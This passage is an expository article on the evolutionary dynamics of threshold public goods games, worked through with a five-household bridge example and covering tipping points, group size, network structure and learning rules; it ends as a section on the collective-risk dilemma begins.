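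Contributing can spread even though a contributor earns exactly 10 less than any non-contributor in its own group, because contributors are, on average, in more successful groups. When half the population contributes, a contributor's group gets a bridge 69% of the time and a non-contributor's group 31% of the time, since a contributor's group always has at least one payment. Contributors then average 17.5 and non-contributors 12.5. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every group is reversed in the overall average.

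### The tipping point and the stable mix

The advantage is zero where the pivot probability equals c/b, which is 10/40:

6p²(1 − p)² = 0.25

Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives p(1 − p) ≈ 0.204, so p ≈ 0.286 or p ≈ 0.714. Contributing has a higher expected payoff than not contributing only when p is between these two values.

If fewer than 29% of households contribute, most contributors lose their money in groups that fall short, and the share of contributors drops to zero. Above this tipping point, the share moves to a stable 71%. If it starts at 90%, for example, most payments are unneeded, non-contributors earn more, and the share falls to 71%. A population without contributors is also stable, because a lone contributor would pay 10 for nothing.

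Both percentages are also the probabilities with which identical households can randomise in equilibrium in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game without refunds. The equation is the same because a household is willing to randomise only if paying and not paying earn the same on average. Equilibrium theory treats the two solutions alike, but under the replicator equation a small disturbance grows at 29% and fades at 71%. Peña and colleagues note that the mathematics also covers a population in which every household pays with the same probability and that probability evolves, since a population where seven in ten households contribute produces the same mix of groups as one where every household pays seven times in ten.

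At the stable mix, about 86% of groups get their bridge, and the average household earns about 27. It would earn 34 if every group had exactly three contributors, but when groups form at random, 37% have four contributors, 19% have five and 14% have too few. Even with random groups, the average would rise to about 30.7 if 90% of households contributed, because nearly all groups would succeed.

The population stops short of 90% because a pivotal payment is worth 40 to each of the five members, but the payer receives only one of these benefits. The average payoff is highest where n × b × the pivot probability equals c, but contributing stops spreading where b × the pivot probability equals c. Peña and Nöldeke call what a contributor's groupmates gain from its choice the external gain. They prove that in many-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of chicken, when evolution does not lead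 to the best outcome, it always leaves fewer contributors than would be best. The bridge with k = 3 is neither game, but the shortfall has the same cause. The shortfall can be small. *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011) gives an example with groups of ten, a benefit that rises almost in a single step at five contributors, and a cost of one tenth of the benefit, in which the payoff at the stable mix comes close to the best possible.

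### One payment, several or all

The outcome depends on whether the good needs one contributor, everyone in the group, or a number in between. The table uses the same n, b and c as before.

| Payments needed | Pivot probability as p rises | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − p)⁴, falls from 1 to 0 | 29.3% contribute, from any mixed start |
| 3 | 6p²(1 − p)², rises to 37.5% and falls | nobody if it starts below 28.6%, otherwise 71.4% |
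| 5 | p⁴, rises from 0 to 1 | nobody if it starts below 70.7%, otherwise everybody |

When one payment is enough, contributing has its greatest advantage while it is rare, because a lone contributor secures a bridge that its group would otherwise lack. There is no tipping point, and the stable share of contributors is 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). At that share, households average 30, the amount a contributor is certain to get. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) contains a less obvious game of this type, in which some players give more as the others in their group give more, but only up to a point, after which they give less. In a group made up almost entirely of such players, one unconditional contributor is enough to raise everyone to a high level of giving. Unconditional contributors are therefore most valuable when they are rare, and the two types coexist.

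If the good is provided only when all n members of a group contribute, contributing becomes more advantageous as the share of contributors in the population grows. Contributing spreads to everyone if that share starts above (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)) and dies out if it starts below, where c is the cost of contributing and b is each member's benefit from the good.

When the threshold is more than one contributor but less than the whole group, the outcome depends on how high the probability that a household's contribution is decisive can get. For the bridge, this probability peaks at 37.5%, so contributing earns at most 0.375 × 40 = 15 on average before the cost. At any cost above 15, the share of contributors falls to zero from every starting point. At a cost of 16, three contributors in a single group would still be a Nash equilibrium, since each would lose 24 by dropping out, but this depends on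 the same three people expecting one another to pay. When groups form at random, a household has exactly two contributors among its four groupmates too rarely to make up for its wasted payments. De Jaegher classifies this case as a prisoner's dilemma and calls the one with a tipping point and a stable mix a "hybrid game".

A temporary rise in cost can permanently eliminate contributing. If the cost goes from 10 to 16 and stays there long enough, contributors disappear. When it returns to 10, their share stays at zero because that is far below the tipping point. De Jaegher discusses this effect, called hysteresis, and adds that populations whose costs lie just under the limit are also at risk from it, because the stable mix is then only slightly above the tipping point. At a cost of 14, the stable mix has 59% contributors and the tipping point is 41%, so contributing dies out if a bad year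 removes a third of the contributors.

### Counting changes of sign

The bridge equation is easy to solve because taking the square root removes the higher powers of p. The case of "three in a boat, two must row" is even simpler. Its pivot probability is 2p(1 − p), and Archetti and Scheuring give the solutions as ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b), which are 15% and 85% when b = 40 and c = 10. The equation is harder to solve for most groups, because for a group of n it contains powers of p up to n − 1. For groups of more than five, there is in general no formula for the solutions.

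Peña and colleagues showed that one can usually do without solutions. Their method starts from the list of gains from switching, which for the bridge is −10, −10, +30, −10, −10. The advantage of contributing is a weighted average of these five numbers, and the weights are the chances of having each number of contributing groupmates. As p rises from 0 to 1, the weight moves steadily from the left end of the list to the right end. The average therefore cannot change sign more often than the list does. Three rules follow, all of which ignore zeros in the list:

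- If the first gain is negative, a population without contributors is stable.
- If the last gain is positive, a population made up entirely of contributors is stable.
- The number of rest points between these extremes equals the number of sign changes in the list, or is smaller by an even number.

The bridge example has two sign changes, so it has either two rest points between 0% and 100% contributing or none, except at a cost of exactly 15, where the two merge into one unstable rest point at 50%. There are two if the average gain from contributing is positive at its peak, and none if it is negative. With k = 1 there is one sign change and so exactly one rest point, which is stable because contributing raises a player's payoff below it and lowers it above it. With k = 5 there is also one sign change, but in the opposite direction, so the rest point is a tipping point.

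When the gains from paying change sign more than once, their signs alone may not determine the number of rest points. Suppose one payment buys stepping stones worth 30 to each household, and three buy a bridge worth another 30. As the number of other households paying rises from zero to four, a household's gain from paying is +20, −10, +20, −10 and −10. These three sign changes allow either one rest point or three. Calculation shows that there is only one, a stable mix in which about 64% of households pay.

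### Who bears the cost, and when

The same method shows which details of the game matter. The table changes one detail of the bridge at a time.

| Rule | Gain from paying when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 groupmates pay | Tipping point | Share of contributors above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who pays loses 10 | −10, −10, +30, −10, −10 | 29% | 71% |
| Contributors split a cost of 30 | −10, −10, +30, −7.5, −6 | 28% | 77% |
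| Contributors pay only if the group succeeds | 0, 0, +30, −10, −10 | none | 73% |
| Contributors pay only if the group fails | −10, −10, +40, 0, 0 | 23% | 100% |
| Each payment is worth 8 to everyone, once three pay | −10, −10, +14, −2, −2 | 41% | 82% |
| S-shaped benefit: 0, 1, 9, 31, 39, 40 | −9, −2, +12, −2, −9 | 30% | 70% |

Sharing the cost among contributors changes little. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, give the example of neighbours piling up sandbags before a flood. A minimum number must turn up to finish the levee in time, and each extra person leaves less work for the others. If too few turn up, each works as hard as possible and the flood still gets in. In the bridge version of this rule, three contributors pay 10 each, four pay 7.50 and five pay 6. Unneeded contributors lose less, so the stable share of contributors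 is higher and about 92% of groups succeed. The tipping point hardly moves, because when few people contribute, most contributors are in groups that fail, where they pay the full 10.

Souza and colleagues also found that contributing can survive even when the total cost is more than the good is worth to any one member, because no contributor bears the total. If the bridge is worth 40 to each household, contributing survives under cost sharing up to a total cost of nearly 50. With fixed payments the limit is 15 each, or 45 in total from three payers. Peña and colleagues later showed that for any threshold above one and below the group size, and any pattern of positive costs, there is a critical level of cost below which a tipping point and a stable mix exist and above which contributors die out.

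That proof requires contributors to pay something even when the group fails. If they pay only on success, the tipping point disappears. The economists Felix Höffler (1999) and Florian Herold (2012) studied this rule, the refund from the previous section, in an evolutionary setting. The first two gains are now zero, so the list has a single sign change, from plus to minus, and any population with some contributors moves to the stable mix of 73%. In a population that already has plenty of contributors, the refund raises their share by only two percentage points. Its larger effect is to let contributing spread from almost nothing. It spreads slowly at first, because when 1% of households contribute, a contributor almost always gets its money back and its average advantage is less than 0.02.

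Herold also considered the opposite rule, under which contributors lose their money only if the group fails. Somebody else would then have to pay for the public good, as when a sponsor returns everyone's deposit once enough people have signed up. Under this rule, contributing costs nothing when enough others contribute, so there is no reason to leave it to them, and every population above the tipping point ends up with only contributors.

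### Benefits that rise in other ways

Some goods need a minimum effort but keep improving beyond it. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Two of them attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. This takes at least three hunters, and four do better. In the model, there is no benefit until k players contribute, and the benefit is then proportional to the number of contributors.

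In the example of the five households' road, each payment of 10 returned 8 to everybody. Suppose the repairs are now useless unless at least three households pay. Nothing else changes, so the new rule only takes benefits away. Contributing always dies out in the linear game, but under the new rule a population that starts with more than 41% contributing moves to a stable mix with 82% contributing and an average payoff of about 24. This happens because the third payment now brings its payer 24 instead of 8. Myatt and Wallace's street lamp example uses the same idea, that discarding small amounts of output can make larger amounts worth paying for.

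The outcome beyond the threshold depends on how much each payment returns. If it returned 12 instead of 8, every payment past the third would return more than it cost, and either everyone or no one would end up contributing. If it returned only 4, contributing would die out, whatever share of the population contributed at first.

An S-shaped benefit has no exact threshold, and the pivotal payment gains its payer much less than in the bridge example, but the rest points in the last row of the table differ from the bridge's by only about one percentage point. Archetti and Scheuring found that the steepness of an S-shaped curve changes the rest points only slightly unless the curve is nearly straight, and they conclude that the threshold game is a good stand-in for many social dilemmas. It is less reliable for predicting whether contributing survives at all. With the S-shaped benefit, contributors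 disappear once the cost exceeds about 12.4, compared with 15 for the step.

Archetti and Scheuring knew of public goods with linear benefits only in experiments, not in nature. If each contribution adds less than the one before, the gain from contributing can change only from positive to negative as contributors become more common, which gives a stable mix of contributors and non-contributors and no tipping point. If each contribution adds more than the one before, the population can end up with everybody contributing or nobody. On an S-shaped benefit curve, contributions add increasing amounts at first and decreasing amounts later, so there can be both a tipping point and a stable mix.

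### Freely chosen amounts

All of this assumes that a household pays a set amount or nothing. *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games* (Deng and Chu, 2011) lets the amount evolve. In its linear game, the population ends up giving nothing. In its threshold game, giving exactly one's share of the threshold is stable against slightly different amounts, but a small number of newcomers who give nothing can bring everyone's contributions down to zero. With an S-shaped benefit and a high enough return, the population settles on giving more than half of what it has, and the same kind of invasion fails. Deng and Chu conclude that the S-shaped game is the better model of cooperation and that a threshold game has little advantage over a linear one.

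Part of the disagreement with Archetti and Scheuring arises because Deng and Chu assume that a player's groupmates always give the population average. Suppose all households give 6 towards the bridge and then 5% switch to giving nothing. The average falls to 5.70, every group raises less than 30, and nobody gets a bridge. Households that gave 6 lose their money and end up worse off than those that gave nothing, so giving nothing spreads.

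The result is different if the groups form at random. A household that gives 6 has an 81% chance that all four groupmates do the same, and it earns about 26.6 on average. A household that gives nothing never gets a bridge, because the others raise at most 24. Giving 6 therefore earns more than giving nothing as long as more than about 62% of households give 6, just as in a fixed-payment game that needs everyone. This compares only two amounts, and a household that gave 12 to cover for a missing neighbour might do better than either. Still, giving one's share is much less fragile when some groups have no newcomers than when every group has the same proportion of them.

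### What survives in more realistic populations

Real groups do not form at random, and real populations are finite. Critics have long argued that models with random groups implicitly rely on selection between groups. If thousands of groups form at once and members of the successful ones have more offspring, contributors can be expected to do well, but biologists do not think this kind of selection is widespread. Károlyi and Scheuring wrote their model to answer this criticism. Its individuals interact with random neighbours instead of forming separate groups that compete with one another, and then random pairs compare payoffs under the copying rule described earlier. The result is exactly the same replicator equation.

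Károlyi and Scheuring also simulated a population of 2,000. They estimated the stable mix by averaging ten runs, and the tipping point by finding the starting share of contributors from which half the runs ended with no contributors. Both were nearly identical to the values calculated for an infinite population. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) also reports close agreement between the replicator equation and simulations of well-mixed populations. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates either contributors or non-contributors, but this can take an extremely long time.

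Hauert and McAvoy show that when strategies spread by inheritance instead of imitation, a standard model of births and deaths leads to a variant of the equation. In this variant, change is faster when the population is doing badly and slower when it is doing well, but the rest points and their stability stay the same.

Whom people compare themselves with matters much more. Károlyi and Scheuring point out that their result depends on comparisons between individuals from different groups. Within a group the non-contributor always earns 10 more, so if households looked only at their own groupmates, contributing would die out from any start. Károlyi and Scheuring expect real populations to lie somewhere between these two extremes. In the bridge example, if a share w of comparisons take place between groupmates, the advantage of contributing becomes (1 − w) × 40 × the pivot probability − 10. When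 one comparison in five is between groupmates, the tipping point rises to 35% and the stable share of contributors drops to 65%. When more than one in three is between groupmates, contributing dies out.

The outcome also depends on how strongly people respond to payoff differences. Fontanari notes that imitation leads to the replicator equation only if the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference. Suppose instead that the household that earned less always copies the one that earned more, however small the gap. A contributor then wins the comparison only if its own group has a bridge and the non-contributor's group doesn't. Even when half the population contributes, which is the most favourable share, this happens only 47% of the time. Contributing therefore dies out although the payoffs are the same as before, because a non-contributor earning 40 against a contributor's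 30 now counts as much as a contributor earning 30 against a non-contributor's nothing. If households compared their average earnings over many bridge projects instead of their latest result, the tipping point and the stable mix would be back at 29% and 71%.

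## Threshold height, group size and who meets whom

If the bridge needs three payments and each costs more than 15, contributing dies out from every starting point. At a cost of 16, contributing can survive if the threshold is either two payments or four.

### Why a middling threshold can be the worst

De Jaegher explains this by the maximum pivot probability, which is U-shaped in k. The pivot probability peaks when a household's groupmates include k − 1 contributors on average, which happens when the share of contributors is 25% for k = 2, 50% for k = 3 and 75% for k = 4. Groups differ most from one another when half the population contributes, so a household is less likely to have exactly k − 1 contributing groupmates at the peak for k = 3 than at the peaks for k = 2 and k = 4.

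With five households, the highest possible pivot probability is 42% for k = 2 and k = 4, and 37.5% for k = 3. At a cost of 16 and a benefit of 40, contributing is worthwhile only if the pivot probability is at least 40%, so only k = 3 falls short. The last two columns of the table describe groups at the stable mix.

| Payments needed | Greatest pivot probability | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups that get a bridge | Average payoff |
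|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | 20% | 68% | 24.0 |
| 2 | 42% | 18% | 32% | 52% | 15.7 |
| 3 | 37.5% | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 77% | 17.7 |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 24.0 |

A higher threshold makes it harder for contributing to get started. With k = 2, contributing spreads once 18% of households contribute, but with k = 4 it needs 68%. De Jaegher treats every starting share as equally likely, which gives contributing an 82% chance of evolving with k = 2 and a 32% chance with k = 4. If contributing starts out rare, the chance with k = 4 is far lower.

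A higher threshold can therefore sustain contribution in a population that already has many contributors, but it can't restore contribution once they are gone. Suppose the cost is 10, the threshold is three and the population is at its stable mix of 71% contributors. If the cost alone rises to 16, contributors disappear. If the threshold also rises to four at the same time, 71% is just above the new tipping point, and the share climbs to 82%.

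The U-shape is clearest when contributing is expensive. At costs between 15 and 16.9, contributing cannot survive at the middle threshold but can at the others. Above 16.9, it survives only if the bridge needs one payment or all five. At a cost of 10, it can survive at every threshold, and the stable share of contributors rises with k, from 29% to 50%, 71%, 92% and 100%. Average payoffs still dip in the middle, from 30 at either end to 27 at k = 3. De Jaegher finds that at low costs the effect of a higher threshold depends on how success is measured.

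De Jaegher connects the result to an old idea in biology, dating back at least to the naturalist Peter Kropotkin, that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. Earlier models supported this idea by assuming that each individual's help makes a bigger difference in a harsh environment. In De Jaegher's model, a pivotal contribution is always worth the same, and a harsher environment requires more animals to join in, for example to bring down larger prey. Real prey that takes more hunters to catch usually also provides more meat and is more dangerous, but the model changes only the threshold.

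A population may also face several thresholds in succession. *Dying to cooperate*, a paper on environmental harshness and human collaboration, describes a model in which cooperation rises to meet a new threshold if the population can reach it and falls if it cannot.

De Jaegher also predicts from the U-shape that cooperation by a few individuals or by nearly all of them is more common in nature than cooperation by half a group. He assumes that every threshold, and every cost between zero and the benefit, is equally likely. In groups of four, 25% of cases then need a single contributor and 25% need all four. Contributing can survive in another 22%, where the threshold is two or three, and cannot survive in the remaining 28%. A lone sentinel and a pack of hunters fit the predicted pattern, but he notes that nobody has studied it systematically, and animals may not face all costs and thresholds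 equally often.

### Larger groups

Olson claimed in *The Logic of Collective Action* that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Nöldeke and Peña analyzed this claim for games with a fixed threshold above one. They assume that identical players cannot agree on who contributes, so everyone contributes with the same probability, and they study the best equilibrium of this kind. In the bridge example, that equilibrium is the stable mix. In the table, the threshold stays at three payments, the cost at 10 and the benefit at 40 for each household, however many households there are.

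| Households in the group | Share that contribute | Average number of contributors | Groups that get a bridge | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 94% | 28.8 |
| 5 | 71% | 3.6 | 86% | 27.1 |
| 10 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 23.4 |
| 20 | 15% | 2.9 | 57% | 21.5 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 50% | 19.9 |
| Limit for very large groups | close to 0% | 2.6 | 49% | 19.4 |

A larger group has more potential contributors, but each is less likely to contribute. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. An earlier paper had called the effect on the chance of success indeterminate.

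If the cost is low enough, the chance of success falls toward a positive level rather than zero as the group grows, as in the table. With a threshold of three, this happens when the cost is below about 27% of the benefit, or 10.8 for the bridge. At higher costs, contributing can survive only in groups up to a certain size. That limit is eleven households for the bridge at a cost of 12, and 22 players in Nöldeke and Peña's example, which has a threshold of six and a cost of one fifth of the benefit.

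When the cost is very low (below about 3.9 for the bridge), the average number of contributors eventually rises with group size while the chance of success keeps falling, so larger groups can waste more money.

Olson also wrote that larger groups fall further short of the best possible outcome, as happens in the bridge example. If exactly three households paid, the average payoff would be 34 in a group of five and 39.7 in a group of a hundred. The stable mix falls short of this by about 7 in the group of five and 20 in the group of a hundred. But the hundred households gain almost 2,000 in total, compared with 135 for the five, because the same three payments benefit many more people.

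Like the stable mix, the tipping point falls as groups get larger, from 29% of households in groups of five to about 1.5% in groups of a hundred. A few enthusiasts spread through a population can therefore get others contributing in large groups when they would fail to in small ones.

The decline depends on nobody knowing who is supposed to contribute. If a hundred households can designate three contributors, those three have the same reason to contribute as they would in a group of five. The decline also depends on the players being identical. Nöldeke and Peña cite a 2002 model of the volunteer's dilemma by Johnson, in which people's costs and benefits differ and are private. In that model, average payoffs rise with group size, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of volunteering is low.

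Keeping the threshold at three while the group grows suits a bridge, but not a project that needs a fixed proportion of its members. Suppose a project needs 60% of the households to pay. With ten households and a threshold of six, a payment is worth at most 10.4 on average, barely more than its cost of 10. The tipping point is 51% and the stable mix only 60%. With fifteen households and a threshold of nine, the maximum is 8.5 and contributing dies out. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in 1984 that, with any positive cost, equilibria in which players randomise disappear once a group with a proportional threshold is large enough. Olson's pessimism is better founded when the threshold grows with the group.

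A group can also become more cooperative by growing, if the threshold grows faster than the group. At a cost of 16, five households that need three payments end up with no contributors. Contributing can survive if one household leaves and three out of four must pay, or if one joins and the threshold rises to five out of six. De Jaegher explains that both changes help because they bring the threshold closer to the group size, which raises the greatest pivot probability.

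### Small populations and the part played by chance

These results assume a population so large that a household's groupmates at any moment are a tiny sample of it. In a small population, a contributor and a non-contributor who compare earnings may well have been in the same group, where the non-contributor always earns 10 more. If 20 households are split at random into groups of five, any two have a 4/19 (about 21%) chance of sharing a group.

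Let N be the number of households in the population and i the number that contribute. For the bridge, the average advantage of contributing is

40 × C(i − 1, 2) × C(N − i − 1, 2) / C(N − 1, 4) − 10.

The fraction is the chance that a household's four groupmates are two contributors and two non-contributors, none of them the household it is being compared with. When half the households contribute, the advantage is 5.0 in a huge population, 3.4 in a population of 20 and 1.4 in a population of 10. With seven households or fewer, it is negative whatever the number of contributors. Pacheco and colleagues found that natural selection can also reverse direction in their model, where the benefit keeps rising beyond the threshold, when the population is about as large as the group.

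Chance also matters more in small populations. With 20 households, contributing has an advantage only when 7 to 13 of them contribute. If eight contribute and two of them happen to copy lucky non-contributors, the population falls below the tipping point and then tends, on average, towards nobody contributing. In a population of 2,000, hundreds of households would have to switch against the trend for the same to happen.

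*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) calculates the chance that cooperation takes over in the two-player stag hunt, in which both players must cooperate to succeed. With 20 players, the tipping point is at 11 cooperators. Under the replicator equation, cooperation always takes over if it starts above that number and disappears if it starts below. In a finite population, the starting number only changes the odds of each outcome. These odds change sharply around the tipping point when players respond strongly to payoffs, but so gradually when they respond weakly that the tipping point hardly matters.

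Chance can also help contributing get started. Under pure imitation, a population without contributors stays that way because there is nobody to copy. If households occasionally try something new, the seven contributors needed in a population of 20 might appear at about the same time. This is far less likely for the 570 or so needed in a population of 2,000.

### Neighbours on a lattice

People usually deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, so contributors can benefit from living near one another. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated this with players on a square grid. In the basic version, each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. Half the players, chosen at random, contribute at the start. Players then tend to copy neighbours who earn more across all their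 groups.

Contributing did best at intermediate thresholds. One set of simulations used groups of 25, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 15 to each member:

- With a threshold of 2, nearly every contributor was in a successful group. Extra contributors added little, so contributors had no reason to cluster, and a modest number lived scattered among non-contributors.
- With a threshold of 17, isolated contributors soon vanished, but the random start had left a few patches dense enough to succeed. These patches grew until most players contributed.
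- With a threshold of 22, hardly any patch was dense enough, and contributors were extinct after about 100 rounds of updating.

The pattern held for several group sizes, on a triangular grid and on a random network. The middle case shows how much neighbours can help. In a well-mixed population where half the players contribute, the chance that exactly 16 of 24 groupmates do is 4.4%. The expected return from contributing is then 15 × 0.044, or about 0.66, less than the cost of 1, so contributing would die out from this start.

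De Jaegher notes that this looks like the opposite of his U-shape, and suggests that contributors benefit most from meeting one another at intermediate thresholds. But the two results also concern different conditions. At a cost of one fifteenth of the benefit, contributing could survive at every threshold in a well-mixed population with groups of 25, given enough contributors at the start. The U-shape appears at higher costs. De Jaegher's model would also predict the failure at a threshold of 22 when 50% of the population contributes at the start, because high thresholds have high tipping points.

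### When neighbours hurt

Simulations can't show whether a population structure helps in general. Li, Broom and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*, derived equations for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. In their model, a random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete for the empty place. Neighbours who earned more have a slightly better chance of winning it.

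In the linear game, contributing spreads more easily on the network than in a well-mixed population. In a well-mixed population, it spreads only if each payment's total value to the group exceeds n times its cost, where n is the group size. On the network, the ratio of value to cost needs to exceed only n²/(n + 2), which is about 3.6 for groups of five. For the five households' road, each payment of 10 is worth 40 in all, a ratio of 4, so contributing dies out when households mix at random but takes over when each has four fixed neighbours.

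For the threshold game, Li and colleagues solved the case in which everyone must contribute. On the network, the tipping point x satisfies

((n − 3)x + 1)^(n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)^(n − 2) × c/b.

For five households and a benefit of 40, the equation becomes (2x + 1)⁴ = 108 × c/40. The table lists the tipping points at four costs.

| Cost of contributing | Tipping point, well-mixed population | Tipping point, four fixed neighbours |
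|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 29% | none, contributing always spreads |
| 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 25 | 89% | 93% |
| 32 | 95% | contributing always dies out |

Fixed neighbours make it easier for contributing to get started when its cost is below about 18, and harder when the cost is above that. Li and colleagues explain the harm at higher costs by noting that a contributor next to a non-contributor pays into projects that are bound to fail, while non-contributors in a tight cluster earn nothing, which is better than a loss. When a place on the border between the two types becomes free, non-contributors may therefore be more likely to fill it. These formulas assume that earnings have only a small effect on who fills an empty place.

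How strongly players respond to payoffs also matters on a grid. In *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, Czárán and Scheuring found that a weaker response can help contributors when contributing costs little and harm them when it costs a lot.

Real networks are uneven, with some individuals belonging to many more groups than others. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* simulated this case with a different kind of nonlinear benefit. When the best-connected 5% of the population contributed at first, contributing could spread to more than 80% of the population at a lower return than in an even network. The return needed was lower still if the individuals in the most small groups were also in the most large groups.

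### Free amounts among neighbours

In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) let each player on such a network give any amount from 0 to 1. The benefit follows an S-shaped curve whose steepest point, T, serves as the threshold. Giving a little more is advantageous if the slope of the benefit curve, multiplied by (n + 2)/n, exceeds the cost per unit. In a well-mixed population, the slope alone has to exceed the cost. With groups of five, fixed neighbours therefore have the same effect as making each unit 40% more productive.

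Their results depend on T in the same way as the bridge results depend on k. Take groups of five, a benefit of four times the cost of a full contribution and a steepness of 5:

- If T is 0.5, contributions settle at 23% of the maximum from any start.
- If T is 2.5, they settle at 63% if they start above 37%, and otherwise fall to zero.
- If T is 4.5, they rise to the maximum if they start above 77%, and otherwise fall to zero.

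In the middle case, the network makes little difference. The formula for a well-mixed population gives a tipping point of 38% and a stable level of 62%. The benefit rises so steeply here that making each unit 40% more productive barely shifts the point at which another unit stops being worth its cost.

Luo and colleagues confirmed their results by simulating 10,000 players on a grid, but everyone started with nearly the same contribution and changes were small, so the simulations did not address the problem Deng and Chu raised, of newcomers who give nothing. Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation*, came closer to testing it, because their players' starting contributions were spread evenly from nothing to the maximum. When the curve was steep and T was 2.5, players who gave too little died out first. Players who gave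 everything then lost to players who gave just enough. In one test, players who gave 0.55 each took over territory from both those who gave 0.1 and those who gave 1, since five contributions of 0.55 add up to 2.75.

Contributions in this model were also highest at an intermediate threshold. As the cost rose, the best threshold fell and the best curve became steeper.

### Thinning out the population

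Contributors can survive without neighbours of their own kind. In Károlyi and Scheuring's model, individuals meet at random, and contributors still coexist with non-contributors. Károlyi and Scheuring also asked what happens if deaths leave some places in the habitat empty.

Suppose every bridge group has five places, some of them without a household. An empty place pays nothing, so it affects the rest of the group just as a non-contributor does. Contributors therefore still tend towards 71% of all places, rather than 71% of households. If 90% of places are occupied, 79% of households contribute, and if 80% are occupied, 89% do. Once occupancy falls to 71%, every household contributes.

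As the population thins further, everyone continues to contribute, but more groups have too few members to succeed. At 50% occupancy, households still gain 17.5 on average, and just above 29% they gain about 3. Below 29%, the share of contributors among all places is under the tipping point even if every household contributes. Non-contributors then earn more, so a slight fall in density past 29% takes the population from universal contributing to none. If one payment is enough for a group to succeed, there is no tipping point and contributing does not collapse.

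In their simulations with 5,000 places, the share of contributors closely followed these predictions. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest testing the collapse on microbes that release substances that benefit the whole colony. A rise in production would then be a sign that it is about to stop. They also point to birds, which breed cooperatively more often in harsh and unpredictable habitats, but call the connection loose. In the model, the death rate doesn't depend on how well the groups do. If failed projects raised it, a population close to collapse might shrink and collapse sooner.

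Variation in group size has a similar double effect. In Károlyi and Scheuring's simulations of groups averaging twelve members, the share of contributors rose with variation at first, then fell with further variation once some groups were too small to reach the threshold. The share rose at first because small groups encourage contributing more than large ones discourage it. For the bridge, going from five households to four raises the stable share by 18 percentage points, while going from five to six lowers it by 13.

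### Learning from others or from one's own results

In the models so far, successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance. People may instead compare their own payoff with a target. In *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2014) studied players who tend to switch strategy when they earn less than their target. Such players don't need to know what anyone else earned. They also can't get stuck permanently with nobody contributing, because dissatisfied players will sometimes try contributing.

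Du and colleagues compared the two ways of learning when payoffs have only a weak influence on choices, and asked whether contributing is more common than not contributing in the long run. The answer depends on how much a player gains by contributing, given the number of groupmates who contribute. In the bridge example, the gains with zero to four contributing groupmates are −10, −10, +30, −10 and −10. Under imitation, the gains count equally and add up to −10, so contributing is less common. Under aspiration, each gain is multiplied by the number of ways to choose that many contributors from the four groupmates, which is 1, 4, 6, 4 or 1. The total is +80, so contributing is more common.

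The weights differ because a population of imitators can drift anywhere between nobody and everybody contributing, while dissatisfied players keep switching in both directions and so keep the share of contributors near one half. The weights correspond to the two ways a household could be uncertain about its neighbours, which led to opposite decisions about whether to pay.

Du and colleagues found that aspiration increases contributions most when thresholds are high, but their payoffs differ from those in the bridge example. Each of ten players starts with one unit. Contributors put theirs into a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all ten, and non-contributors also keep their own unit. If too few contribute, everyone ends up with nothing. The table shows how large r must be for contributing to be the more common choice.

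| Contributors needed out of ten | Imitation | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of seven, a contribution is wasted only if at least seven of the nine others contribute, which is rare when each is about as likely to contribute as not. If the group misses the threshold, contributors end up no worse off than non-contributors, who lose their unit too.

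With the bridge's payoffs, where contributors to a failed project lose their 10 and non-contributors lose nothing, aspiration instead favours contributing most at the middle threshold. If the other members each decide by coin toss, a player's chance of being pivotal is 37.5% for a threshold of three, 25% for two or four, and about 6% for one or five. At a cost of 10, contributing is the more common choice only when the threshold is three. Under imitation, the threshold does not affect which choice is more common, because the comparison always adds one gain of 30 to four losses of 10.

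## Contributing to prevent a loss: the collective-risk dilemma

In the bridge game, a group that misses the threshold fails to gain a benefit. Many real groups instead contribute to prevent a loss, which may not happen even if they fall short. Researchers study such situations with the collective-risk dilemma, a threshold game in which each player loses what they have kept with probability r if contributions miss the target.

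### How risk changes the incentives

Suppose the five households live beside a river, and each has belongings worth 40 on the ground floor. Three payments of 10 will fund a flood wall that is certain to keep the water out. Without the wall, a flood ruins everyone's belongings with probability r.

A household that doesn't pay has 40 left if the wall goes up, and (1 − r) × 40 on average if it doesn't. A household that pays has 10 less in either case. As with the bridge, a payment changes the outcome only if exactly two neighbours also pay. It then raises what the household can expect to keep from (1 − r) × 40 to 40, a gain of r × 40. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, derive the general formula for a large population that forms groups at random:

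advantage of contributing = r × b × pivot probability − c

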